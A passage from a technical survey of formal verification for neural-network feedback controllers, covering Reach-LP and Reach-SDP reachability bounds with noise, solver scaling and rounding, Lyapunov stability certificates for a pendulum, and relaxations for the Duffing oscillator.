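The analyst knows only that each νₖ lies between −ν̄ₖ and ν̄ₖ and each ωₖ between −ω̄ₖ and ω̄ₖ. To cover every possible measurement, the analyst computes CROWN's affine functions over the current box widened by ν̄ₖ on each side. Substituting them into the plant gives

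a·x⁺ ≤ m·x + n + (aBΥ)·ν + a·ω,

where m, n and Υ have the same meaning as in the noise-free bound. With each noise at its worst limit, the two new terms raise the bound by

Σₖ |(aBΥ)ₖ| ν̄ₖ + Σₖ |aₖ| ω̄ₖ.

The invented controller from the linear-programming section, for example, had the upper affine function −0.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 0.1. In the direction of the cart's velocity, aBΥ is (−0.2, −0.8). Sensor noise of up to 0.01 in each measurement adds 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.01 to the bound, and a disturbance of up to 0.01 in the velocity adds another 0.01. A controller that reacts ten times as strongly would amplify the sensor noise ten times as much. These additions recur at every step. Random noise would partly average out, but a guaranteed bound has to allow for the worst value each time.

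The paper's printed formula has an error. It chooses the limit for the process noise by the sign of aB, which has one entry per control input, but it should use the sign of a. For the cart and the direction x₁ − x₂, aB is −0.5, so the printed rule would choose the lower limit for both disturbances. If each disturbance is at most 0.01 in magnitude, the two contributions cancel, although the worst case is 0.02, so code that followed this rule would not be sound.

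For the quadrotor, Everett and colleagues allowed sensor noise of up to 0.001 and process noise of up to 0.005 in every state. They also used Euler's method, which updates each position using the velocity at the start of the step and ignores any acceleration during it. At maximum tilt, this misplaces the quadrotor by nearly 0.02 metres in a single step, more than the noise allowance covers. If the control is constant during the step, the exact update is also linear, so using it would remove this error without complicating the analysis.

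Reach-SDP could also include bounded noise by appending each noise term to v with an interval constraint. For the quadrotor, this would lengthen v from 77 to 89 entries.

### A plant with 270 states

The largest plant Everett and colleagues tested is a model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 states and three control inputs. Bounding all 270 states took about 25 seconds on a desktop computer. A box in this space has 540 sides, but the closed formula bounds each one with a sum of 270 terms.

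This shows that Reach-LP can run at this size, but not that its bounds are useful there. Everett and colleagues plot only two of the states and report neither the bounds' error nor any safety property proved with them. If the bounds were too loose, a uniform partition could not fix them, because cutting every coordinate once gives 2²⁷⁰ cells, about 10⁸¹.

Reach-SDP would be impractical for this plant in the form used for the cart. The products of the 540 sides would need 146,070 multipliers, not counting any for the neurons, and each step would require solving 540 such programs. Using an ellipsoid would reduce the multipliers for the current set to one, but the solver would have to choose more than 36,000 numbers to describe the next set.

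### Ten hidden layers

To see how depth affects running time, Everett and colleagues trained networks for the double integrator with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each. Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds on each network, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds on the ten-layer one. The test didn't measure how much looser either method's bounds become with depth.

The next table gives the size of one Reach-SDP program. Each ReLU, including the clipping neurons, has three multipliers of its own and one for each of the other ReLUs.

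| Loop | Entries in v | Distinct matrix entries | Network multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 1 layer of 5 | 10 | 55 | 42 |
| Double integrator, 2 layers of 5 | 15 | 120 | 102 |
| Double integrator, 10 layers of 5 | 55 | 1,540 | 1,482 |
| Quadrotor, 2 layers of 32 | 77 | 3,003 | 2,625 |

Solvers such as Mosek find the multipliers with an interior-point method, which keeps the matrix strictly inside the permitted region by adding a penalty that grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero. The method then weakens the penalty step by step so that the solution can move toward the optimum.

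Each of these steps requires solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per multiplier if the solver poses the problem efficiently. The solution time grows with the cube of the number of equations. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so it can make each step 64 times slower. If the quadrotor's network had ten hidden layers of 32 neurons, it would need about 54,000 multipliers, and storing the linear system would take 23 gigabytes of memory.

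All of this is the work for one program, and a polytope with 12 facets needs 120 of them over ten steps.

In theory, the growth in Everett and colleagues' test is polynomial, because interior-point methods solve semidefinite programs in polynomial time, as Zhang and colleagues note. Everett and colleagues describe it as apparently exponential, and a steep polynomial can look that way over ten data points. The 800 seconds also depend on the implementation, since Entesari and colleagues ran Reach-SDP far faster on a similar problem.

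### Using fewer multipliers

The simplest way to shrink the program is to leave out the pairwise constraints. For the quadrotor, this reduces the number of network multipliers from 2,625 to 210. The bound remains valid, since leaving out a constraint is the same as setting its multiplier to zero, but it may be looser. Judging by the earlier experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, leaving out the pairs from different layers will probably loosen it most.

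SDP-CROWN takes this approach much further, using one extra multiplier per layer and no large matrix. In tests by Chiu and colleagues, this made it fast enough for large image classifiers, but its bounds were looser than a full semidefinite program's.

### Splitting the matrix into blocks

Another response uses the zeros in the matrix. In a feedforward network, each layer depends directly only on the one before it, so most entries that link distant layers are zero. A matrix with suitable zeros can be split into small blocks, for instance

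(2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2)

= (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 2),

where each bracket is one row. Neither matrix on the right has a negative eigenvalue, so their sum can't have one either. Checking the original 3 × 3 matrix therefore reduces to checking two 2 × 2 blocks.

Whether such a split always exists depends on a graph with one point for each row, in which two points are connected if the matrix entry linking them may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has a connection between two points that aren't neighbours on the cycle. For a chordal graph, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of blocks with no negative eigenvalues, one for each group of mutually connected points that can't be enlarged. The same holds with "negative" replaced by "positive", which is the version Reach-SDP requires.

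Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, applied this to DeepSDP. A specification that relates the network's output to its input creates a long cycle without shortcuts. They remove it by treating the last hidden layer as connected to every other layer, even where the entries are zero. Each block then covers two neighbouring layers, the last hidden layer and the constant 1. A second decomposition separates the last layer again. They prove that the first decomposition gives the same bounds as the original program. The second is sound and lost no accuracy in their experiments, but they only conjecture that this always holds.

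The proof compares the decomposition with a version of DeepSDP that omits pairwise constraints between layers, because these would fill in some of the zeros. The decomposition therefore omits them too, much as the layer-wise programs described earlier do. Xue and colleagues cite a counterexample against multipliers for pairs of neurons, but it can't apply to the pairwise constraint in Reach-SDP, because that constraint follows directly from the slope limits of the ReLU.

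The method was tested on networks trained to simulate a pole balanced on a cart, with four states and no separate controller. Connecting t copies of a network gives a prediction t steps ahead, so long horizons produce very deep networks. For the smaller network, with 50 hidden neurons per copy, the original program often ran out of memory at eight steps. For the larger one, with 160 per copy, it sometimes ran out at three steps, on a server with 692 gigabytes of memory. The matrix for the larger network at three steps has 484 rows. The first decomposition reduces the largest blocks to 121 rows, and the second reduces most of them to 81.

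But simply passing the solver the dual of the original program helped nearly as much. This often made solving more than ten times faster, and on the larger network it was more than three times as fast as the first decomposition. The speedup surprised Xue and colleagues, who suspected the solver's internal heuristics were responsible. Another likely cause is the size of the linear system. The original form has one equation for each of the 117,370 distinct matrix entries, and storing that system would take about 110 gigabytes. The dual has one equation per multiplier, probably a few thousand.

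The second decomposition scaled best, and the comparison with the dual program extends to 30 steps, or 4,800 hidden neurons. The dual program was faster on shallow networks. Neither decomposition splits a wide layer, so the method would help little with the quadrotor's controller. Its two adjacent hidden layers would stay together in one block containing at least 65 of the 77 rows.

### First-order and low-rank solvers

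First-order solvers avoid the large linear system by using only gradient information. Each iteration takes less time and memory, but the solver usually needs many more of them and stops at a less accurate answer.

Low-rank solvers, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used for doubly non-negative programs, save memory by storing only a thin factor of the matrix. In their scaling test, the interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with only 121 hidden neurons. The low-rank solver handled that network, but its results still require the computationally demanding certificate search described earlier.

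Recent timings for semidefinite methods come mostly from networks outside a control loop. For example, Khalife and colleagues reported 258 seconds per bound for the ACAS Xu networks in 2026.

### Turning a solver's output into a proof

As with the cart, rounding can leave a small positive eigenvalue where the containment theorem allows none. The risk is greatest at the optimum, where b is so low that the largest eigenvalue is zero and any further decrease would make it positive.

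An engineer can still obtain a proof by treating the solver's output as a guess and checking it:

1. Set any multiplier that must be nonnegative but came out slightly negative to zero.
2. Recompute the matrix M from the network's weights and the corrected multipliers. Floating-point numbers are fractions, so a computer can do this exactly.
3. Find a number ε that is guaranteed to be at least as large as every eigenvalue of M.
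4. Bound the length of v over the current set and raise b by ½ε‖v‖².
5. Use the enlarged set, not the solver's original one, as the starting set for the next step.

The third step needs care because ordinary eigenvalue software also rounds. One way is to choose a small δ, compute an approximate factor R with RᵀR ≈ δI − M, and then compute the difference E = δI − M − RᵀR exactly. If the absolute values in each row of E add up to at most η, no eigenvalue of M exceeds δ + η. This requires one factorisation, which takes far less work than solving the program.

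If every entry of the quadrotor's vector lies between −10 and 10, ‖v‖² is at most 7,700. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the correction to b is less than 0.00004. With ε = 10⁻⁴, which a first-order solver might return, the correction is 0.385, almost the full width of the goal box in the first coordinate. A less accurate solver saves time, but the larger correction can make the proof fail.

Raising b without using a bound on v isn't always enough. In the one-neuron loop, the exact proof gave the constraint y − x ≥ 0 a multiplier of 1. If the solver returns 0.9999 instead, the sum of the three terms becomes

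−½x² + 1.0001x − 0.0001y + ½ − 2b.

When y is negative enough, this is positive for every b, so the matrix always has a positive eigenvalue. A ReLU never outputs a negative y, so the proof can use the constraint y ≥ 0. A multiplier of 0.0001 on this constraint cancels the extra term, and setting b = 0.50006 then completes the proof.

The engineer can also prevent the problem by requiring all the matrix's eigenvalues to be below a small negative number. Rounding errors smaller than this margin can't invalidate the proof, and the bound becomes only slightly looser if the margin is small enough.

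*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) verifies the solver's code instead of its output. It describes a first-order solver written in Rust, with machine-checked proofs that the linear algebra routines are correct. The researchers wrote the solver by hand, had the AI model Claude generate the proofs, and believe theirs is the first verified solver of its kind. They did not verify that the solver converges, so an engineer would still need to check each answer.

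Reach-LP needs a simpler precaution, rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down throughout the calculation. For both methods, the proof applies to a network that computes with exact numbers, but the quadrotor's computer rounds every sum. If the engineer can bound the resulting error in the control input, the analysis can include it as another source of bounded noise.

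## An inverted pendulum: certificates that hold for all time

The reachable sets in the previous sections cover only a finite number of steps. Reach-SDP proved that the cart is in its goal box at step six, but the proof doesn't cover step seven. The same quadratic constraints can also prove that a loop's state stays in a region forever and settles at a chosen point.

An inverted pendulum is a rod balanced above its pivot. Its upright position at rest is an equilibrium, meaning a state that the loop maps to itself. The equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to it. To prove that a set belongs to this region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, is positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If V falls wherever V ≤ 1, the set V ≤ 1 is invariant, meaning the loop can't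 leave it.

The linear loop used earlier to show how errors grow has such a function, V(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² + ¼x₂². V falls to a fifth of its value at every step, which proves that the loop converges from every starting state. Recomputing the boxes could not prove this because they stopped shrinking.

Finding a certificate is harder with a neural network in the loop. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) recall in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding whether a loop converges is in general NP-hard, even with a single neuron. Practical methods therefore look for a certificate, which may not exist even when the loop is stable.

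### One neuron and a local sector

Let x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.4y with y = tanh(x). Without the neuron, the state would grow by 20 per cent per step. Because tanh levels off, the neuron can offset this growth only near zero. The loop has two more equilibria, at x = ±1.915, and the region of attraction of zero is the interval between them.

The sector [0, 1], which contains tanh everywhere, can't prove any of this, since it permits y = 0 and the state then grows. For inputs between −1 and 1, the sector narrows to [0.76, 1], so (y − 0.76x)(x − y) ≥ 0. With V(x) = x², the following identity holds:

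V(x⁺) − V(x) = −0.8(y − 0.76x)(x − y) − 0.64(y − 0.35x)² − 0.0896x².

No term on the right is positive, so V falls by at least 8.96 per cent. The next state is therefore also between −1 and 1, where the sector still holds, so the same argument applies at every later step.

A proof of this kind exists for any range short of ±1.915. On [−2, 2] the lower slope drops to 0.482, which permits y = 0.482x and x⁺ = 1.007x, so the proof fails. The method finds the entire region of attraction in this loop, but usually finds only part of it in loops with more states and neurons.

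### The matrix inequality

The general method, from *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020), separates the activation functions from the linear part of the loop, as Reach-SDP does. Let s be the list of all neuron inputs and y the list of all neuron outputs, both measured relative to their values at the equilibrium, which we place at x = 0. Then the control u is a known linear function of y, and s is a known linear function of x and y.

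The user chooses a range −r ≤ sᵢ ≤ r for the inputs of the first layer. Interval arithmetic carries this range through the later layers, and each neuron's range gives it a sector [αᵢ, βᵢ]. The Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. A semidefinite program looks for P and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) − xᵀPx + Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − αᵢsᵢ)(βᵢsᵢ − yᵢ) < 0

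for every x and y that are not both zero. The left-hand side is a quadratic in (x, y), so the condition is that its matrix has only negative eigenvalues. The entries of that matrix are linear in P and the multipliers.

A second condition keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the range where the sectors hold. For each row wᵢ of the first weight matrix,

wᵢP⁻¹wᵢᵀ ≤ r².

The left-hand side is the square of the largest value of wᵢx on the ellipsoid. A Schur complement makes this condition linear in P too.

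Together, the two conditions prove that the loop converges from everywhere in the ellipsoid:

1. If x lies in the ellipsoid, every neuron's input is within its range, so every sector constraint holds and the sum over neurons is nonnegative.
2. The matrix inequality is strict, so V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −ε‖x‖² for some ε > 0.
3. V(x⁺) is therefore at most 1. The next state also lies in the ellipsoid, and the first two steps apply again.
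4. Adding up the decreases gives ε Σ‖x(t)‖² ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ 1. An infinite sum of squares can stay below a fixed number only if its terms go to zero, so x(t) converges to zero.

Many matrices P may satisfy these conditions. To get a large ellipsoid, the program minimises the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries.

### The pendulum experiment

The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kilograms, a length of 0.5 metres and a friction coefficient μ of 0.5. Its angle θ from upright follows

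ml²θ̈ = mgl sin θ − μθ̇ + sat(u),

where sat clips the motor torque to between −0.7 and 0.7 newton metres. Yin and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning, with steps of 0.02 seconds. It has two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases, so the upright position is an equilibrium.

The plant is nonlinear because it contains sin θ. The analysis replaces sin θ with θ − q, where q = θ − sin θ, and treats q like the output of one more neuron. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees) on either side, q lies between 0 and 0.087 times θ. A local sector also bounds the clipping, with a lower slope of 0.7 divided by the largest command the network can give over the chosen range.

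They set r to 0.1 for the first layer. On that range, tanh lies in the sector [0.9967, 1], so the certificate covers only states where the first layer is almost linear.

The solver found an ellipse from which every trajectory converges to upright. Yin and colleagues plot the ellipse but don't give its area. We know only that it lies within 42 degrees of upright. Gravity's torque is 0.736 sin θ newton metres, which exceeds the motor's limit between about 72 and 108 degrees from upright, so no controller can hold the pendulum still at those angles.

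A single small program covers all time. Its unknowns are the three distinct entries of P, 64 multipliers for the network, and a few more for the sine and the clipping. Reach-SDP would need a separate program for every facet and every step, each with 2,208 multipliers for the same 64 neurons. Much of the difference is because Yin and colleagues leave out the pairwise constraints.

Zhang and Xu do give an area for the same controller in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*. They replace sin θ with θ and let the pendulum's length vary from 0.49 to 0.51 metres. Their certified ellipse has an area of 1.56 radians times radians per second. The friction coefficient printed in the paper is 0.05, a tenth of the value in the original experiment, so the two ellipses may not be comparable.

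To judge that area, we can compare it with the area from which some controller could recover the pendulum, using the linear model with a length of 0.5 metres. At each angular velocity, the recoverable angles span 2 × 0.7/0.736 = 1.90 radians, whatever the friction. Zhang and Xu consider velocities between −6 and 6, so at most about 23 of the 60 units of area in their state set are recoverable. The certified ellipse covers 7 per cent of those 23 units. This network may not recover the pendulum from all of those states, so the fraction doesn't measure exactly how conservative the certificate is.

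### Why the certified region can be too small

A method that uses one quadratic Lyapunov function for all states can fail to certify a loop that converges. Consider the loop x⁺ = −0.3x − 1.7y with y = max(0, x), which multiplies positive states by −2 and negative ones by −0.3. Starting at 1, the state goes to −2, then 0.6, then −1.2, shrinking to 0.6 times its size every two steps. The loop converges from every starting state. But with one state, a quadratic Lyapunov function can only be a multiple of x², and the method can't certify this loop because x² rises from 1 to 4 in the first step.

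*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses both neural networks and quadratic functions as Lyapunov functions. It describes the neural ones as more expressive and the quadratic ones as often easier to train and interpret. Even a more expressive function can miss part of the region of attraction. In one of the paper's pendulum examples with a generous torque limit, simulations converged from many states outside the certified region.

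A larger r leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but makes every sector wider. For tanh, the lower slope falls from 0.997 at r = 0.1 to 0.895 at r = 0.6 and 0.632 at r = 1.4. The proof must also cover the case where each neuron is independently at the worst edge of its sector. Beyond some r, the program has no solution. Yin and colleagues suggest solving it for a grid of r values and keeping the largest ellipsoid.

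A sector constraint applies to each step separately. If a neuron receives an input of 1 at two steps in a row, the sector [0.76, 1] allows it to output 0.76 the first time and 1 the second, although a tanh neuron would give the same output both times. The certificate therefore has to cover a neuron whose slope changes from step to step within the sector, and such changes can destabilise a loop that would be stable with the real neuron.

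### Constraints that link time steps

The slope restriction links outputs over time in the same way that the pairwise constraint links two neurons. Suppose the slope of an activation function stays between m and L. At step k, let

dₖ = Lsₖ − yₖ and eₖ = yₖ − msₖ.

The off-by-one constraint states that, for any last step N,

Σ eₖ(dₖ − dₖ₋₁) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from 0 to N and d₋₁ is zero.

To see why, note that neither dₖ nor eₖ decreases as the input grows, so we can treat e as a nondecreasing function of d and let F(d) be the area under its graph from 0 to d. F is convex, so eₖ(dₖ − dₖ₋₁) is at least F(dₖ) − F(dₖ₋₁). These differences sum to F(d_N) − F(0), which is at least zero because F(0) = 0 and F is never negative.

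Individual terms can be negative. For example, if a tanh neuron receives 2 and then 1, with m = 0 and L = 1, the terms are 0.999 and −0.607. Only the running total must be nonnegative. Control theorists call such a condition an integral quadratic constraint because the sum becomes an integral in continuous time.

The sector [0, 1] alone allows a neuron that receives 1 twice to output 0 and then 1. The off-by-one constraint rules this out, because the terms would be 0 and −1.

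Using the constraint requires tracking dₖ₋₁ for every neuron, so the Lyapunov function depends on these values as well as on the state. For a plant with 4 states and a network with 64 neurons, P grows from a 4 × 4 matrix to at least 68 × 68.

Yin and colleagues tested the constraint on a car steering along a lane at 28 metres per second. The model has four states, and the network again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The certificate also covers actuator errors of up to 10 per cent, including unmodelled dynamics.

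| Constraints on the neurons | det(P⁻¹) at r = 0.6 | Largest r with a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Local sectors | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 0.67 |
| Local sectors and off-by-one | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.4 |

The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det(P⁻¹), not to det(P⁻¹) itself, as they state. The certified volume therefore grew by a factor of 1.85, not 3.4, and each axis became about 17 per cent longer on average. The gain could be greater at larger r, but they don't report volumes there.

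The certified ellipsoid contains the states that V ≤ 1 allows when the remembered values are zero, as they are at the start. Later they are usually not zero, and the state can temporarily leave the ellipsoid before converging. An engineer who needs to keep the state away from an obstacle should check the larger set of states that satisfy V ≤ 1 for some remembered values. The pendulum ellipse has the same limitation because that analysis used an off-by-one constraint for the sine.

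The off-by-one constraint belongs to a larger family, the Zames–Falb multipliers, which can also link steps further apart. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020) describes them as the most general class of time-invariant multipliers known for functions that never decrease and have no memory. Zhang and Xu cite later work using multipliers from this family that also depend on future time steps, which they say gives stronger stability results and potentially larger regions.

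### Polynomial Lyapunov functions and exact descriptions

The loop x⁺ = −0.3x − 1.7y, where y is the neuron's output, has no Lyapunov function that is quadratic in x alone, but V = x² + 4y² works. As the state moves from 1 to −2 to 0.6, V falls from 5 to 4 to 1.8. V can weight positive and negative states differently because it equals 5x² when x is positive and x² when x is negative.

Detailleur and colleagues search for functions of this kind, where V can be a polynomial in the state, the control and all the neuron outputs. They describe each ReLU exactly, with the same two inequalities and product equation as before. A set defined by polynomial constraints like these is called semialgebraic. Since V depends on neuron outputs, the program must describe the network twice, once for the current state and once for the next. It searches for a sum-of-squares certificate, in which products of inequalities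 serve as additional constraints.

With the richer class, V can fall at every step even when the loop is unstable. Detailleur and colleagues illustrate this with the loop x⁺ = 2x. On the interval from −½ to ½, the function V(x) = ⅕(x² − 4)² falls by at least x² at every step. But V is largest at zero within that interval, so it falls as the state moves away from zero. Earlier methods avoided this problem by restricting V to a small class such as xᵀPx. Detailleur and colleagues instead require either that every part of V has its minimum at the equilibrium or that the region is invariant. In the second case, V can be any nonnegative function in the class that falls by at least ‖x‖² at every step, because adding up the decreases again proves convergence.

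The region is now also unknown, and the problem is no longer convex because it contains products of the region's polynomial and the multipliers. The algorithm therefore starts from a small region found by linearising the loop, then alternates between improving the multipliers and improving the region's shape. Each round gives a valid certificate and a region at least as large as the last.

They tested it on the plant

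x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u),

with the control clipped to [−1, 1]. No controller can bring the state back once |x₂| reaches 2. The network has two layers of five ReLUs and two clipping neurons, and imitates a predictive controller. After seven rounds, with polynomials of degree six, the algorithm returned a region bounded by a fourth-degree curve. It is smaller than the set of states for which the original controller can find a plan, but it also includes some states outside that set. The paper gives neither its area nor the running time, and the last round stopped because of the solver's numerical tolerance.

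Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so the method can't describe it exactly. Detailleur and colleagues propose replacing it, when designing the network, with

y = cx/√(1 + (cx)²),

which has a similar shape for c = 1.171 and an exact semialgebraic description. A replacement for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, works the same way. With these functions, they proved that a mass on a spring with nonlinear damping converges from every starting state, using a fourth-degree V.

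Other work has used sums of squares on pendulums. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) found a fourth-degree V for the inverted pendulum, for angles within 0.3 radians and angular velocities within 1.4 radians per second. It reports a much larger region than other methods, but shows the comparison only as a plot. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) certifies a controller for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. The proof is local because the motors' limits make recovery from some states impossible.

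### Plants with uncertain matrices

A certificate for one pair of matrices A and B does not cover a slightly longer pendulum. Zhang and Xu allow each entry of A and B to lie in a given interval and look for a single P that works for all of them. Since the inequality must hold at every step, the proof also covers a plant whose matrices change from step to step. If the pendulum's length is unknown but fixed, the engineer does not need this extra coverage, and requiring it may shrink the certified region.

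A Schur complement turns the inequality into an equivalent one that is linear in A and B. Every matrix in the intervals is a weighted average of the corner matrices, in which each entry is at one end of its interval, so checking the corners is enough. But with n states and m control inputs, there can be 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾ combinations of corners, or 64 for the pendulum.

To avoid listing them, Zhang and Xu bound the combined effect of all the intervals inside one larger inequality. They give three versions and prove that all three certify the same regions. For the pendulum, the fastest took 0.54 seconds, against 2.99 for the corners, and reduced the area only from 1.561 to 1.560. The difference is much larger for a row of carts linked by springs, with stiffness and damping uncertain by 5 per cent:

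| Carts | Corners: time | Corners: volume | Fastest version: time | Fastest version: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 s | 0.531 | 0.098 s | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 s | 288.9 | 0.142 s | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 s | 2,051 | 0.169 s | 2,036 |
| 4 | over 3 hours | none | 0.320 s | 22,473 |

### Designing a controller with the same constraints

When designing a controller, both the controller and P are unknown, and the inequality contains products of the two. For a linear controller u = Kx, solving for P⁻¹ and KP⁻¹ instead of P and K makes the problem convex. This substitution doesn't carry over directly to a network, whose layers also multiply each other.

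Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid the difficulty by keeping the networks fixed. The networks are part of a plant model learned from data, and the task is to find a controller for that plant. The model is bilinear, meaning that it includes products of states and control inputs. They write each nonlinear term f(x) as Δ(x)x and treat the matrix Δ as an uncertainty that satisfies quadratic constraints. The controller can measure Δ as it runs and adapt to it, so it can do more than a fixed linear law. Solving a convex program gives the controller and a guarantee that the loop converges near the chosen equilibrium. The method is conservative because the controller must work for every matrix that the constraints allow, including ones that the networks never produce.

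Other methods train a neural controller under such constraints. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) aims for dissipativity, which limits how much generalised energy a system can give out relative to what it takes in. Shah and Cortés warn that adding constraints to reinforcement learning could slow it down and limit what the network can express.

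*Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) designs a network for the inverted pendulum with two layers of four neurons each, using ratios of polynomials. The design aims for stability from every state, even when the pendulum's length is uncertain and the angular velocity has bounded noise. The torque limit is 1 newton metre, which is enough to hold the pendulum still at any angle.

### Invariant regions and reachable sets

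A loop that starts in an invariant region never enters an avoid set outside that region, however long it runs. This guarantee doesn't depend on the starting time, and it still holds after a disturbance moves the state to another point in the region. A list of reachable sets gives no such guarantee after its last step.

Reachable sets are better for proving that a loop reaches a target by a deadline. In the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.4 tanh(x), the multiplier proof shows that V falls by at least 8.96 per cent per step. From x = 1, this guarantees |x| ≤ 0.1 only after 50 steps. The best proof with the same sector guarantees it after 21 steps, and the loop actually takes 13. Reachable sets could use a narrower sector at each step as the state shrinks, which would tighten the bound.

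Reachable sets also don't need an equilibrium, and the starting set can be anywhere. The ground robot passes an obstacle on the way to its destination, which is hard to handle with an ellipsoid around the destination, because an ellipsoid large enough to contain the start may also contain the obstacle. Reachable sets can follow the robot past the obstacle, and each step's set can be checked against a different avoid set.

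An engineer can combine reachable sets with an invariant region. If the bound at step N lies inside the region, the reachable sets cover the first N steps and the region covers the rest. The network then needs only a local certificate near the equilibrium, where its sectors are narrow. The reachable sets are enough by themselves if the bound at a later step lies inside the bound at an earlier one. The loop then stays forever in the union of the bounds between those steps, although this doesn't prove that it converges.

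## Nonlinear plants: the Duffing oscillator and the 2026 verification competition

Reach-SDP and Reach-LP assume that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input. The quadrotor fitted this form after a change of variables, and the proof for the pendulum used a sector to bound the plant's one nonlinear term. Other plants contain powers, products of states or several trigonometric functions, and the analysis has to relax these as well as the neurons. These plants also usually have no exact formula for the state at the end of a time step.

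### The Duffing oscillator

The Duffing oscillator is a mass on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Everett and colleagues used it to test an extension of Reach-LP to polynomial plants. With position x₁ and velocity x₂, it follows

ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 0.6x₂ − x₁³ + u.

Their framework uses Euler's method, which for a step of 0.3 seconds gives

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂⁺ = −0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3u.

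As in Reach-LP, CROWN first replaces the network with affine bounds, so in a facet direction a = (a₁, a₂) the next state is at most

m·x + n − 0.3a₂x₁³.

Without the last term, maximising this would be a linear program. Maximising a general polynomial is NP-hard, so the method introduces a new variable s = x₁² and writes x₁³ as x₁s. The objective and the equation defining s are then both quadratic. The method reduces other higher-degree terms the same way. For example, x₁x₂x₃x₄ becomes s₁s₂, with s₁ = x₁x₂ and s₂ = x₃x₄.

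The semidefinite relaxation then works as it does for neurons. Its matrix has one row each for 1, x₁, x₂ and s, regardless of network size, because CROWN has already eliminated the neurons.

Everett and colleagues computed reachable sets for six steps with a neural network controller. The sets contained all the sampled states but were looser than those for linear plants, which they attribute to the relaxation of the dynamics. They plot the sets but give no error values or running times. The plot doesn't show how much of the error comes from the plant rather than from the network or the wrapping effect.

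### How much the relaxed cube can be wrong

We can work out the plant's share by hand for x₁ in [−1, 1]. Let T be the matrix entry for x₁s and S the entry for s². At x₁ = 0, the rows for 1, x₁ and s are

(1, 0, s), (0, s, T) and (s, T, S),

and this matrix has no negative eigenvalue only if T² ≤ s(S − s²). Nothing here limits S, so T can be arbitrarily large. The program printed in the paper contains only the limits on the states and the equations for the new variables, which would make the bound infinite. The plotted sets are finite, so the code presumably includes further limits.

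The natural constraints are s ≤ 1 and s² ≤ s, which hold because s lies between 0 and 1. The second gives S ≤ s, so T² ≤ s²(1 − s). The right-hand side is largest at s = ⅔, where |T| can reach 0.385. The relaxation therefore allows the cube of 0 to take any value from −0.385 to 0.385, which can shift the next velocity by up to 0.115 in either direction.

One more constraint reduces this. Both 1 − x₁ and s + x₁ + ¼ are nonnegative, since the second equals (x₁ + ½)². Multiplying them and using s = x₁² gives

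x₁s ≤ ¼ + ¾x₁,

so the cube of 0 is at most 0.25. No convex region containing the curve can do better at this point, because the line touches the curve at x₁ = −½ and x₁ = 1. Everett and colleagues cite the semidefinite relaxation as the tightest among existing convex techniques, but as with a single ReLU, that depends on which constraints the program contains.

Whether the error reaches the final bound depends on the direction and the controller. With u = 0, the bound on x₂⁺ over the box is exact, because −x₁ and −x₁³ are both largest at x₁ = −1. With u = −1.5x₁ and the direction x₁ + x₂, the part of the bound that depends on x₁ is the maximum of 0.25x₁ − 0.3x₁³, which is 0.088. The relaxation with s ≤ 1 and s² ≤ s gives 0.128. Adding the constraint x₁s ≥ ¾x₁ − ¼, the mirror image of the line above, lowers this to at most 0.1.

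### Why an Euler step is not a proof

Relaxing the network and relaxing the plant both enlarge the computed set. If CROWN's two affine functions are a distance w apart at some state, that gap adds a range of 0.3w to the next velocity, and relaxing the cubic term adds more. Neither relaxation can remove a state that the model reaches, but replacing continuous time with Euler steps can move the set away from the states that the plant reaches.

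Suppose the oscillator starts at rest at x₁ = 1, with u = 0. Because the starting velocity is zero, Euler's method leaves the position at 1 after 0.3 seconds, but the spring actually pulls it to about 0.918. If the initial set is a box with half-widths of 0.01 around the starting state, the Euler model puts the next position between 0.987 and 1.013, and none of the true positions lies in that interval. If the avoid set contained all positions below 0.95, the check would pass even though every trajectory would be in the avoid set.

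This happens even if the method bounds the Euler model exactly. Smaller steps reduce the error, but without a bound on the remaining error, the result is proved only for the Euler model.

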